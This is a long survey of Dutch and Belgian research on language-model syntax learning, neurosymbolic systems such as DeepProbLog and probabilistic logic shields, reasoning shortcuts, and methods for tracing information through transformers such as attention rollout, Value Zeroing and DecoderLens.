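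Agreement is also one of the easier things to learn. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the agreement benchmark MultiBLiMP fairly simple, since Goldfish models average 95.8 percent on it in European languages. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words like "any" in many languages, and some of its scores are much lower. Six models averaged 66.7 percent on it in Icelandic, compared with 86.4 percent on MultiBLiMP, and 87.5 percent in Greek, compared with 98.6 percent. The Icelandic BLiMPPI score is based on only 47 sentence pairs. Still, a model that has learned agreement in a language may not have learned much else about its grammar.

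### Learning from what children hear

Parents speak to small children in short, repetitive sentences, and many researchers believe that this helps children learn. A 2021 study by Philip Huebner and colleagues seemed to show that such speech helps neural networks too. Their model, trained on 5 million words of speech to children, did about as well on grammar as one trained on 30 billion words.

Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison at Groningen with equal amounts of text. They trained small transformers on transcripts of adults talking to children, or on Wikipedia, in English, French and German. The sets contained between 2.3 and 4.3 million words. The English sentences averaged 6 words in the transcripts and 25 in Wikipedia. These are the results for models that predict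 the next word:

| Test | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English) | 61% | 61% |
| Zorro (English, simple vocabulary) | 76% | 69% |
| Subject and verb, English | 60% | 71% |
| Subject and verb, French | 64% | 80% |
| Subject and verb, German | 69% | 81% |

Models trained on speech to children scored higher only on Zorro, the test that Huebner's group had designed. Part of the advantage came from Zorro's items about questions, because questions make up 40 percent of the English transcripts.

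The choice of words in a test can also favour one of the models. "Daddy" occurs 7,028 times in the transcripts and five times in the Wikipedia text, while "president" occurs 49 times in the transcripts and 1,473 times in the Wikipedia text. Padovani and colleagues therefore built two new sets of pairs, each based on the word frequencies of one source. Both sets included common and rare words, but only words that both models had seen. Training on speech to children still gave no advantage in learning syntax. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark, likewise concludes that books are the more suitable training text for small models.

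This evidence concerns only the text of child-directed speech, so it does not show how much such speech helps children. A transcript leaves out the tone of voice, what the parent and child are looking at, and the child's replies. These may provide most of the benefit.

### Whether a good fit explains anything

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, both in Nijmegen, argued in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) that researchers should not treat a model as a theory of how people process language just because it makes the same errors as people. A model that worked like the human mind would behave like people, but different mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour, as when a quartz watch and a pendulum clock show the same time.

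Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues went further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They think computational models can help build theories, but they call current AI systems "decoys" at best and offer a proof that creating human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. Michael Guerzhoy replied that year that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the data and doesn't account for the built-in tendencies of particular learning systems. If Guerzhoy is right, the proof fails, but the logical objection doesn't depend on the proof.

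That objection seems correct, but it applies to some of this research more than to the rest. Lakretz and colleagues had already described their LSTM as a "hypothesis generator", comparable to an animal that biologists study to get ideas about humans. They worked out how the network handles number, derived two predictions about people, and found by testing people that one of them failed. The objection also doesn't undermine the learnability argument, which depends only on the fact that a network learned the rule, regardless of how children's minds work.

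The objection matters more for studies such as *When Context Misleads* (2026), by Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues at Utrecht. They gave ten language models short Dutch stories in which, for example, Megan eats a pear but does not eat an apple, and the next day "again" eats an apple. Readers tend to miss the contradiction because an apple has already been mentioned. The models, too, gave "apple" a higher probability after this story than after one that mentioned only pears. For the two models that the team compared with eye-tracking data, people looked longer at the word when the model gave it a lower probability.

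The fit is good, but at least two mechanisms could produce it. Psychologists explain the human error by a search through memory that retrieves a similar but wrong item. Language models tend to raise the probability of any word that is already in the text, relevant or not. Takmaz and colleagues think the two may be related, since attention in a transformer also works by matching a query against stored items. They also cite a finding that larger models, trained on more text, predict human reading times less well than smaller ones, which is a problem for anyone who hopes better models will be better theories.

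## Combining logic with neural networks at KU Leuven, 2018 to 2026

Luc De Raedt's group at KU Leuven tries to build systems in which people can read at least part of the process without having to search for it. Lakretz and colleagues had to switch off 1,300 units one at a time to find the two that carry a subject's number to its verb. De Raedt's group writes the rules it already knows in a readable form and trains a neural network only for what is hard to write down, such as what a handwritten 3 looks like. Anyone can then see how the system adds 3 and 4 to get 7, but not how it recognised the 3.

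This is a form of neurosymbolic AI, and its weak point is the link between the rules and the neural network. The rules refer to a "3", but the network determines which images count as a "3". If it classifies them wrongly, people can still read the rules but will misunderstand what the system is doing.

### DeepProbLog

The group started from ProbLog, a programming language that De Raedt and others published in 2007. A ProbLog program consists of facts with probabilities, and rules. In the standard example, a burglary has a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either one sets off the alarm. Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she hears it, and her probability of hearing it is 0.5. The alarm stays silent with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and goes off with a probability of 0.28, so Mary calls with a probability of 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14.

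Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, added the "neural predicate", a fact whose probability comes from a neural network. Their best-known task is to add two handwritten digits. The program needs one rule:

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B

The sign ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". X and Y are images, and the network's only job is "digit", which gives each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. To find the probability that the sum is 7, the system goes through four steps:

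1. It collects the facts and rules that bear on the question, here the eight pairs of digits that add up to 7, and runs the network on both images.
2. It turns them into a logical formula ("the first is 0 and the second is 7, or the first is 1 and the second is 6", and so on).
3. It compiles the formula into a circuit in which every "and" is a multiplication and every "or" an addition.
4. It enters the network's probabilities and calculates the result.

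Suppose the network thinks that the first digit is a 3 with probability 0.8 or a 5 with probability 0.2, and that the second is a 4 with probability 0.9 or a 2 with probability 0.1. Only 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 make 7, so

P(sum is 7) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

The training examples give only the sum, not the separate digits. If the right sum is 7, the error is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. The circuit also gives the rate at which the 0.74 would change with each of the network's outputs. The rate is 0.9 for "the first digit is 3", which is the probability that the second digit is the 4 needed to make 7, and 0.1 for "the first digit is 5". The error signal therefore pushes the probability of the 3 upward nine times as strongly as that of the 5. Ordinary neural network training then adjusts the network's weights.

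A longer version of the work, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compares the system with an ordinary network that goes straight from the two images to one of the 19 possible sums:

| Training examples | DeepProbLog | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

The ordinary network had to learn addition as well as the digits, so the table mainly shows how much a correct rule helps when data are scarce. In a more impressive second test, the researchers put the digit network trained on these sums into a program for adding two-digit numbers. Without further training, the program was right 93.4 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for an ordinary network trained on 15,000 sums of two-digit numbers.

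The readable part can also contain quantities that the system learns. In one experiment, the researchers replaced 80 percent of the training sums with random numbers and added a rule that some fraction of the sums is random. The system estimated that fraction at 80.3 percent and still got 73.2 percent of the test sums right, compared with 8.8 percent for the ordinary network.

One of the 2018 tasks was to solve short arithmetic problems written in English, each containing three numbers. The program left four choices open: the order of the numbers, the first operation, whether to swap the intermediate result with the remaining number, and the second operation. Neural networks read the text and made these choices, and the answer was right 96 to 97 percent of the time. A reader can check which operations the system chose, such as subtraction and then multiplication, but not which words led it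 to choose them.

Exact calculation can take a lot of computation. Two images of digits allow 100 combinations, and each further image multiplies that number by ten. A good circuit reduces repeated work, but in the worst case the amount of computation still grows exponentially. Preparing the circuit took 0.01 seconds for adding two digits and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game with four visible cards. The system can store a circuit and reuse it for every question of the same form, which saves a lot of work during training. Later systems, some from Leuven, refine or approximate the calculation.

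### Models that predict through named concepts

DeepProbLog needs someone who knows the rules, but for many tasks people can name the relevant properties without knowing the rule that connects them to the answer. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network designed for such tasks. Its first part predicts named concepts, such as "red" and "round", and its second part predicts the answer, such as "apple", from those concepts alone. People label the concepts in the training data. They can later correct a wrong concept and see whether the answer changes, which provides a simple counterfactual explanation.

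The second part is often an ordinary neural network, in which case nobody can read how it combines the concepts. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, replaced it with a list of rules that the system learns. David Debot and Giuseppe Marra work in Leuven, the other four researchers elsewhere. In each rule, every concept must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. A neural "selector" looks at the input and decides which rule to apply:

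P(answer is yes) = Σ over rules r of P(r | input) × P(the concepts satisfy r)

Suppose the two rules for "apple" are "red and round" and "green and round". For some picture, the system gives "red" a probability of 0.9, "green" 0.1 and "round" 0.8. The selector gives the first rule a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.05. The probability of "apple" is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.688.

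Because the list is finite, people can check it before anyone uses the system. On photographs of celebrities, Debot and colleagues verified that their model would never predict wavy hair for someone it had marked as bald, whichever rule the selector chose. On coloured digits, the model correctly learned that colour is irrelevant to whether a digit is even. The accuracy was also good (in percent):

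| Task | Bottleneck model with a neural second part | Debot and colleagues | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 97.4 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| The same, without the concepts "0" and "1" | 72.5 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
| Three attributes of a face | 50.3 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Opinions in written reviews | 83.7 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

The result in the second row is somewhat suspect. Without the concepts "0" and "1", the rules can't tell a 0 from a 1, yet the system still gets most of the sums right. The missing information must therefore reach the answer through the selector, a neural network that nobody can interpret.

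Debot and colleagues prove that with three suitable rules (one that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that forbids every concept), the selector can produce any answer, and the rules then explain nothing. To discourage this, training rewards rules that resemble the concepts present in the examples, which should help but doesn't guarantee that the problem is avoided. The checks made in advance hold for every rule on the list, but they can't show whether the selector picks a rule on a sensible basis.

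Two papers from 2025 continue both lines of work. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* is about concepts arranged in a hierarchy, and *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* is about models in which some information bypasses the concepts.

### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

The Leuven group has also used logic to restrict reinforcement learning agents, which try out actions and learn which ones earn a reward. A traditional shield checks each action against a safety rule and rejects the unsafe ones. It has to treat every action as either safe or unsafe, even when the agent's sensors give uncertain information about what is in front of it.

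Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use a ProbLog program to calculate how likely each action is to be safe. If π(a) is the probability that the agent would choose action a in its current situation, the shield changes it to

π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) / Σ_b π(b) × P(safe | b)

In their example, a car's sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If braking is always safe and the car would otherwise accelerate or brake with equal probability, the shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.14 / 0.64, or about 0.22. Because the car may still accelerate, training also penalises the agent whenever the shielded choice remains risky.

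Yang and colleagues tested this in two simple grid games and a car-racing game. With noisy sensors, their agent broke the safety rules 51.3 percent less often than a standard agent without a shield, and 24.5 percent less often than one with a traditional shield, while earning slightly more reward. The second comparison is more informative because the standard agent had no safety sensors. It still slightly favors their agent, because the researchers tuned that agent for the fewest violations and the traditional shield had nothing to tune. When they compared their agent with one using a tunable variant of the traditional shield, which they also tuned, theirs broke the rules 13.5 percent less often.

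In the racing game, the traditional shield caused 18 percent more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected grass near the car but not the car's momentum. Any shield, including the Leuven one, is limited by how well it describes the danger.

Looking further ahead made the agent safer but soon became impractical. In one of the grid games, looking three steps ahead instead of one cut the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57, but the circuit grew from 116 elements to 8,246. With four steps, the circuit had 373,676 elements and a single evaluation took 27 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), which builds on these shields, notes that people may also find it cumbersome to write exact rules for several steps ahead.

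### Right answers from wrong concepts

The Leuven researchers had already encountered the main objection to this approach in 2019. They gave DeepProbLog three images of digits, the third showing the sum of the first two, with no other labels. The network soon learned to read every image as 0, which satisfied the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. Adding a term to the training error that rewarded variety among the digits solved the problem, but only when the term had enough weight.

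In another experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues showed the system pictures of two coins, labelled only "same" or "different". Of 100 runs, 11 reached the intended solution, 33 reached another that fitted the labels equally well, such as one with heads and tails reversed, and the rest failed. When the researchers also labelled one coin as heads or tails in ten pictures, 92 runs reached the intended solution.

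Researchers now call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analysed them systematically and concluded that they cast doubt on how trustworthy and interpretable existing neurosymbolic systems are. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a more recent introduction co-written by Emile van Krieken of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, uses the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops every time it should, so its training error is zero.

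In general, let g be the concepts that are really present, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rules. The network has found a shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, although α(g) ≠ g for some of them

More data of the same kind won't teach the car to tell pedestrians from red lights, because the rule treats them alike. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules.

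The confusion is harmless as long as the car only has to stop. But if somebody reuses the network in an ambulance, with a rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Even when the car stops correctly for a pedestrian, its explanation is wrongly given as a red light. The explanation is faithful in one sense, because the variable named "red light" did trigger the rule. To discover that the name is wrong, someone has to test what the variable responds to, which is the same work that researchers in Amsterdam and Tilburg do on hidden states.

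DeepProbLog's addition task cannot be solved by a shortcut when the network classifies each digit separately and the training data contain all the sums. Two images of the same digit c must add up to 2c, so the network can only be right if it classifies both as c. Its success with two-digit numbers is further evidence that it had learned the real digits.

For tasks that do allow shortcuts, researchers have proposed many remedies, including these:

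| Remedy | How it works | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People mark the pedestrians and red lights in training images | Expensive, and in the worst case every combination of concepts needs labels |
| Extra rules | A new rule breaks the symmetry, e.g. red and green lights exclude each other | Impossible where the rules are fixed, as in addition |
| A second task | The network learns the product of two digits as well as their sum | Needs more labels, and some second tasks don't help |
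| Reconstruction | The system must redraw the image from its concepts | Allows concepts to swap places, and is hard with real street scenes |
| Prototypes | The network compares each image with a few labelled examples of every concept | Examples of a concept must resemble one another |

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototypes, which need far fewer labels than full supervision. But Marconato and colleagues list results for four remedies, including concept labels and prototypes, on a realistic driving task, and none removed every shortcut.

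A more modest approach is to make the system indicate where it is uncertain. Researchers train five to ten networks on the same task and push them to use different concepts. One network may label pedestrians as red lights, while another labels red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their outputs then gives low confidence for both concepts but high confidence for green lights, so people can see which explanations to distrust and which concepts to label first.

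The later Leuven systems rely on labels for much of their protection. Debot and colleagues trained on data in which people had labelled every concept, and Yang and colleagues used sensors trained separately to an accuracy above 99 percent. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives up an advantage of DeepProbLog, whose network could learn to recognise digits without digit labels. Labels also don't fully protect a system that learns its own rules, since it may recognise every concept correctly and still learn a wrong rule that fits the training data.

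### Large language models

Most of this evidence comes from small systems with a short list of concepts. A large language model has no such list, and nobody has written down the rules it should follow, so the theory of reasoning shortcuts doesn't apply to it directly. Marconato and colleagues consider it an open question whether these models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and they expect that the theory will need extending.

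There is some evidence of a similar problem in a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues, in which language models had to name the relevant symbols in a task and write a program that uses them. The models sometimes made up symbols that did not match the input and still reached high accuracy. A model might, for example, misidentify the objects in a picture but count them correctly. An ambiguous rule supplied by people can't be the cause, because the model writes the program itself.

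Researchers also use large models to label concepts for the smaller neurosymbolic systems when human labelling would be too expensive. Training on huge numbers of captioned pictures probably teaches the large models to separate many everyday concepts, such as colours and shapes. But they still get some basic visual concepts wrong, and a system that learns from their labels may also learn their mistakes.

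## Tracing how information moves through a transformer, 2020 to 2024

The attention weights that every transformer computes are an unreliable guide to what the model is doing. They look readable when plotted as lines between words, and many researchers presented such plots as explanations. From 2020, researchers in Amsterdam and Tilburg worked out why the weights are unreliable and looked for better ways to follow information from the input words to the output.

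### Why attention weights mislead

A large attention weight has little effect when the value it multiplies is small. Models often give large weights to punctuation marks and other tokens that carry little meaning, but Goro Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2020 that for frequent tokens, larger weights tend to go with smaller values, so the two partly cancel out. Other researchers had already found that quite different weights could lead to nearly the same prediction, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts, so a model's output doesn't identify one attention pattern as its cause. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that attention could still be one plausible explanation among several.

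Attention is also harder to interpret in deeper layers, because from the second layer on every position holds information from several words. In "The letters from my aunt", suppose that "from" attends to "letters" in layer 1 and picks up its plural number. In layer 2, "aunt" can then get the plural by attending to "from", so a plot of layer 2's attention would suggest that the following verb depends on a preposition.

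In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small six-layer transformer to read openings such as "the key to the cabinets" and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was right 96 percent of the time. In the examples they plotted, the attention weights differed from word to word in the lowest layers but were almost uniform above layer 3. The network can hardly have treated all words alike, since it nearly always predicted the verb correctly. Above layer 3, the positions probably held such similar mixtures of information from the words that it mattered little which one the network attended to.

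### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input words. Both start by correcting for the residual connection, the step in which a layer adds the result of attention to what the token's representation already was. If W is the table of attention weights in a layer, averaged over the calculations that run side by side, the corrected table is

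A = 0.5 × W + 0.5 × I

The identity matrix I gives every token a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on all others. Half of each token's new representation therefore counts as old content and half as the result of attention.

Attention rollout treats each corrected weight as the share of information that passes along a connection. To find how much of an input word reaches a position higher up, it multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the routes. This is the same as multiplying the tables of all L layers:

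rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Attention flow treats attention weights as pipe capacities. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a standard algorithm finds the largest total flow from a position down to an input word.

Suppose a text has two tokens and the network has two layers. After the correction, the first token's weights are 0.75 and 0.25 in layer 1 and 0.70 and 0.30 in layer 2. The second token's are 0.10 and 0.90, then 0.25 and 0.75. There are four routes from the first token's final representation down to the input:

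| Route | Weights on the way down | Rollout (product) | Flow (smallest weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To input 1 through position 1 | 0.70, 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.70 |
| To input 1 through position 2 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.10 |
| To input 2 through position 1 | 0.70, 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| To input 2 through position 2 | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.30 |

Rollout gives the first token 0.555 from input 1 and 0.445 from input 2. Flow gives 0.80 and 0.55, or 0.59 and 0.41 when scaled to add up to 1. The original attention weights in layer 2 would have given the opposite ranking, because before the correction the first token gave 0.4 of its attention to its own position and 0.6 to the other.

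In deeper networks, routes share connections, so the total flow can't be found by simply adding up the flow along each route. This makes attention flow slower to compute than attention rollout. Doubling the length of a text requires about four times as much computation for rollout and about sixteen times as much for flow.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods against "blank-out" scores. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation with these scores over 2,000 sentences. It would be 1 if a method always ranked the words in the same order as blank-out:

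| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At the top layer, rollout and flow agree with blank-out much better than raw attention does. They also agree better with gradients (0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow, against 0.46 for raw attention). But in this small network, raw attention in layer 1, where each position still holds a single word, scores 0.69 for agreement with blank-out, which is about as good as rollout at the top layer.

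The advantage also shrank on a more realistic model, DistilBERT, a compact language model trained further to classify film reviews as positive or negative. At its top layer, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because of the simplifying assumptions. They also warned that in left-to-right models, where later tokens are hidden, rollout and flow would favour the first words of a text unless researchers corrected for this.

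### What rollout leaves out

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, found that attention rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens. They also pointed out that it can't distinguish evidence for a decision from evidence against it, and that it gives the same result for every decision, so a photograph of a dog and a cat would get one map for both "dog" and "cat". They left attention flow out of their experiments because it was too slow.

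The weight of 0.5 for the residual connection is another weak point. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, list it as a drawback and cite evidence that attention has relatively little influence compared with the residual connection. In the example with two tokens, raising the residual weight to 0.9 would give the first token 0.89 from its own input, while lowering it to 0.2 would give only 0.39 and reverse the ranking.

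Both teams still multiplied tables from layer to layer but replaced the attention weights in them with better measures. Chefer and colleagues start from the decision they want to explain and pass a fixed amount of "relevance" backwards through the network, then combine it with gradients and keep the positive part. Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI, splits the output of the attention step into one vector per input token and gives a larger share to tokens whose vectors lie closer to that output. In their tests on classifying reviews and predicting verbs, ALTI was more faithful than gradient methods in identifying the words that mattered.

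ALTI still leaves out the feed-forward network, the processing step that follows attention in each layer. This network holds most of a layer's parameters and can change a representation considerably, so a score that omits it may not accurately reflect what the layer passes on.

### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, took the whole layer into account by measuring its output. Their method, Value Zeroing, tests how much token i draws on token j in a layer. It sets the value vector of j to zero, runs the rest of the layer as usual, and compares the new output for i with the original:

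score(i, j) = 1 − cos(output of i with j's value set to zero, original output of i)

Value Zeroing keeps the attention pattern and removes only what the word j contributes through it. Deleting j would also change the queries and keys, and so the attention weights of the whole sentence. Any difference in the output might then come from the changed attention weights.

Take the sentence "The letters from my aunt ___ late." Suppose that the blank gives a weight of 0.6 to the full stop and 0.4 to "letters". Representations have two entries, the blank's old representation is (1, 0), and the values are (0.1, 0) for the full stop and (0, 2) for "letters". Leaving aside the other steps in the layer, the output is

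(1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 2) = (1.06, 0.8)

Without the full stop's value, it becomes (1, 0.8), which points in almost the same direction, so the score is 0.0004. Without the value of "letters", it becomes (1.06, 0), and the score is 0.20. The full stop therefore contributes almost nothing, even though it gets more attention than "letters".

The Tilburg and Amsterdam team tested the method mainly on BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence in both directions and fills in hidden words. They took 4,276 sentences from BLiMP, used half to train BERT further on the task, and kept the other half for testing. In each sentence, a single cue word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT chose correctly 96 percent of the time, and 99 percent after the further training, so it must use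 information from the cue word.

The first evaluation measured how much of each method's total score went to the cue word. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the cue word a larger share than the other measures of context mixing did. Raw attention did worse than random scores.

For the second, they trained a probe on each layer to read singular or plural from the hidden state at the blank, and measured its description length with Voita and Titov's online code. They reported the result as compression, where a value of 2.45 means that a thousand labels take about 408 bits instead of 1,000. After the further training, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. These are the same layers where Value Zeroing showed the blank drawing more on the cue word.

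The third evaluation used blank-out scores again, with rollout combining each method's scores across layers. The table gives the rank correlations for the second and third evaluations:

| Method | Probes, original BERT | Probes, after training | Blank-out, original BERT | Blank-out, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
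| Attention weights times size of values | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The correlations with the probes are weaker evidence than they seem. BERT has only 12 layers, and the probes improve steadily from the bottom to the top, so any score that rises with depth would correlate strongly with them. One gradient method, whose scores rise towards the bottom, had correlations of −0.96 and −0.99 for the same reason. The matching jumps at layers 4 and 9 are better evidence.

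The blank-out results matter more because they concern what the model does. Value Zeroing had the highest correlation, but it was still weak at 0.31. Rollout of plain attention weights did slightly worse than random scores on BERT, although it had reached 0.71 on Abnar and Zuidema's small network. So a method that works on a small network trained for one task may fail on a general language model.

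Kobayashi and colleagues argued in 2021 that BERT mostly preserves each token's representation and mixes in little information from other tokens. Mohebbi and colleagues replied that residual connections preserve representations that earlier layers have already mixed. This is a fair reply, but their Value Zeroing method doesn't change the residual connection, so it doesn't measure how much a token keeps from the layer below.

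They also acknowledged that nobody has a gold standard for what happens inside a model, that the method works only for transformers, and that they had tested it only on BERT-style text models. Later that year they applied it to speech.

### Several cues at once

Real texts often contain several cues to the same grammatical choice. In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) studied BERT and GPT-2 on short Wikipedia biographies in which the models had to supply the last pronoun. In a text about the actor Ron Masak, the model has to supply "his" after "much of", and it has four cues: the first name, the last name, "actor" and "He".

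Measured with Value Zeroing, BERT's representation of the missing pronoun drew mostly on the first cue, while GPT-2's drew mostly on the later ones, especially the last. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the names with "he" or "she", so BERT drew on the first cue because it came early, not because it was a first name.

A large contribution to the representation doesn't prove that the model uses it to choose the pronoun. The researchers therefore added a second test, which they call value patching. They wrote a version of each text about a person of the opposite gender and saved its value vectors. They then ran the original text, replaced the value of one token in one layer with the saved one, and measured the effect:

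patching score = P(right pronoun) − P(right pronoun after the replacement)

The results agreed. Replacing the first cue reduced BERT's confidence the most, while replacing later cues reduced GPT-2's the most. But when GPT-2 had only two cues, a first and a last name, the first name mattered more, which makes sense because a last name rarely indicates gender. Raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern in the same texts.

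The agreement between the two tests makes the finding fairly convincing for these two models. Amirzadeh and colleagues describe it as a difference between transformers that read in both directions and those that read from left to right, but they tested only one small model of each type. They also analysed only texts where the model chose the right pronoun. GPT-2 did so in 67 percent of cases before further training and 78 percent after, and its mistakes may come from relying on other words.

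### Letting the decoder read earlier layers

Scores between tokens show where information came from but not what that information is. For left-to-right models, researchers could already use the "logit lens", which computes word probabilities from a middle layer's hidden state as if it came from the last layer. The logit lens doesn't work for the encoder of an encoder-decoder model, in which one transformer (the encoder) processes the input and another (the decoder) generates the output.

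Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, found a simple alternative. The decoder normally receives the encoder's top layer. They gave it an earlier layer i instead, without any further training, and let it write:

DecoderLens(input, i) = decoder(f(encoder layer i))

Here f is the rescaling that the model normally applies before the decoder. The output is ordinary text, so people can read it.

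They asked Flan-T5, a question-answering model, for the capitals of 193 countries. For one version of the model, these were some of the answers to the question about Colombia:

| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 8 | "What is the capital of Colombia?" |
| 12 | "The capital of Colombia is Bogotá." |
| 16 | "Colombians are a very friendly people." |
| 19 | "Buenos Aires" |
| 24 (top) | "bogota" |

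All three sizes of the model answered normally capitalised questions better from some middle layer than from the top one, but did best on lowercase questions from the top layer. Langedijk and colleagues suspect this is because the model splits 188 of the lowercase names into pieces, compared with 87 of the capitalised ones, and has to reassemble them first.

A small transformer trained to find variable values that make a logical formula true gave a clearer picture of intermediate steps. One formula required exactly one of "not a" and "not d" to be true. At layer 3, the model made both a and d false, which satisfies each half separately but breaks the rule that connects them. At layer 4, it corrected this by making d true. In formulas joined only by "and", each variable can be read off separately, and the model often solved these by layer 3.

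A translation model made similar progress when translating into French a sentence about an appearance on a shopping channel in late 2017. Using the output of layer 4, the decoder wrote that a television channel had been put up for sale. With layer 5 the translation was nearly right, but "late" appeared only at layer 11 of 12. In the most closely studied version of the speech recogniser Whisper, which has 24 encoder layers, the first seven layers usually gave no text, and mostly correct transcripts began in the second half.

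DecoderLens is limited mainly because its decoder has learned to read only the top layer. An earlier layer may contain the right information in a form the decoder can't use, so an empty or irrelevant output doesn't show that the information is missing. Fluent output can also mislead. The logic decoder produced correctly formatted answers even from random noise, so the format came from the decoder alone. DecoderLens is therefore better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them, and Langedijk and colleagues recommend combining it with other methods.

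### Which methods researchers still use

Rollout is still used mainly in work on images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists two standard ways to attribute a transformer's output: rollout and relevance propagation, the kind of method Chefer and colleagues developed. It doesn't list flow, and a likely reason is the amount of computation flow requires. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that rollout has no theoretical justification and describes several successors that add gradients to it.

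Rollout's results on images are mixed. On an industrial inspection task in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), it identified the important regions better than attention in the last layer alone. On another dataset, it did worse than a method that hides random parts of the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that rollout's maps are stable but nearly flat, so they don't locate anything. Rollout also can't handle newer image transformers that merge patches as they go. On two models where it does work, *HiLRP* (2026) measured how often each method's highest score fell on the right object. Rollout scored 64 and 48 percent, while a method that combines attention with gradients scored 74 and 86 percent.

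Newer measures for language models still trace attention through the layers, but they replace the attention weight with a fuller measure of each token's contribution. *Contribution Weights* (2026) also accounts for the direction and size of the values, and tests this measure on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, measures how closely each token's contribution aligns with the change in the receiving token, then adds up direct and indirect contributions. Other researchers have moved from measuring attention to changing it. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) call the move from plotting attention to intervening on it a paradigm shift.

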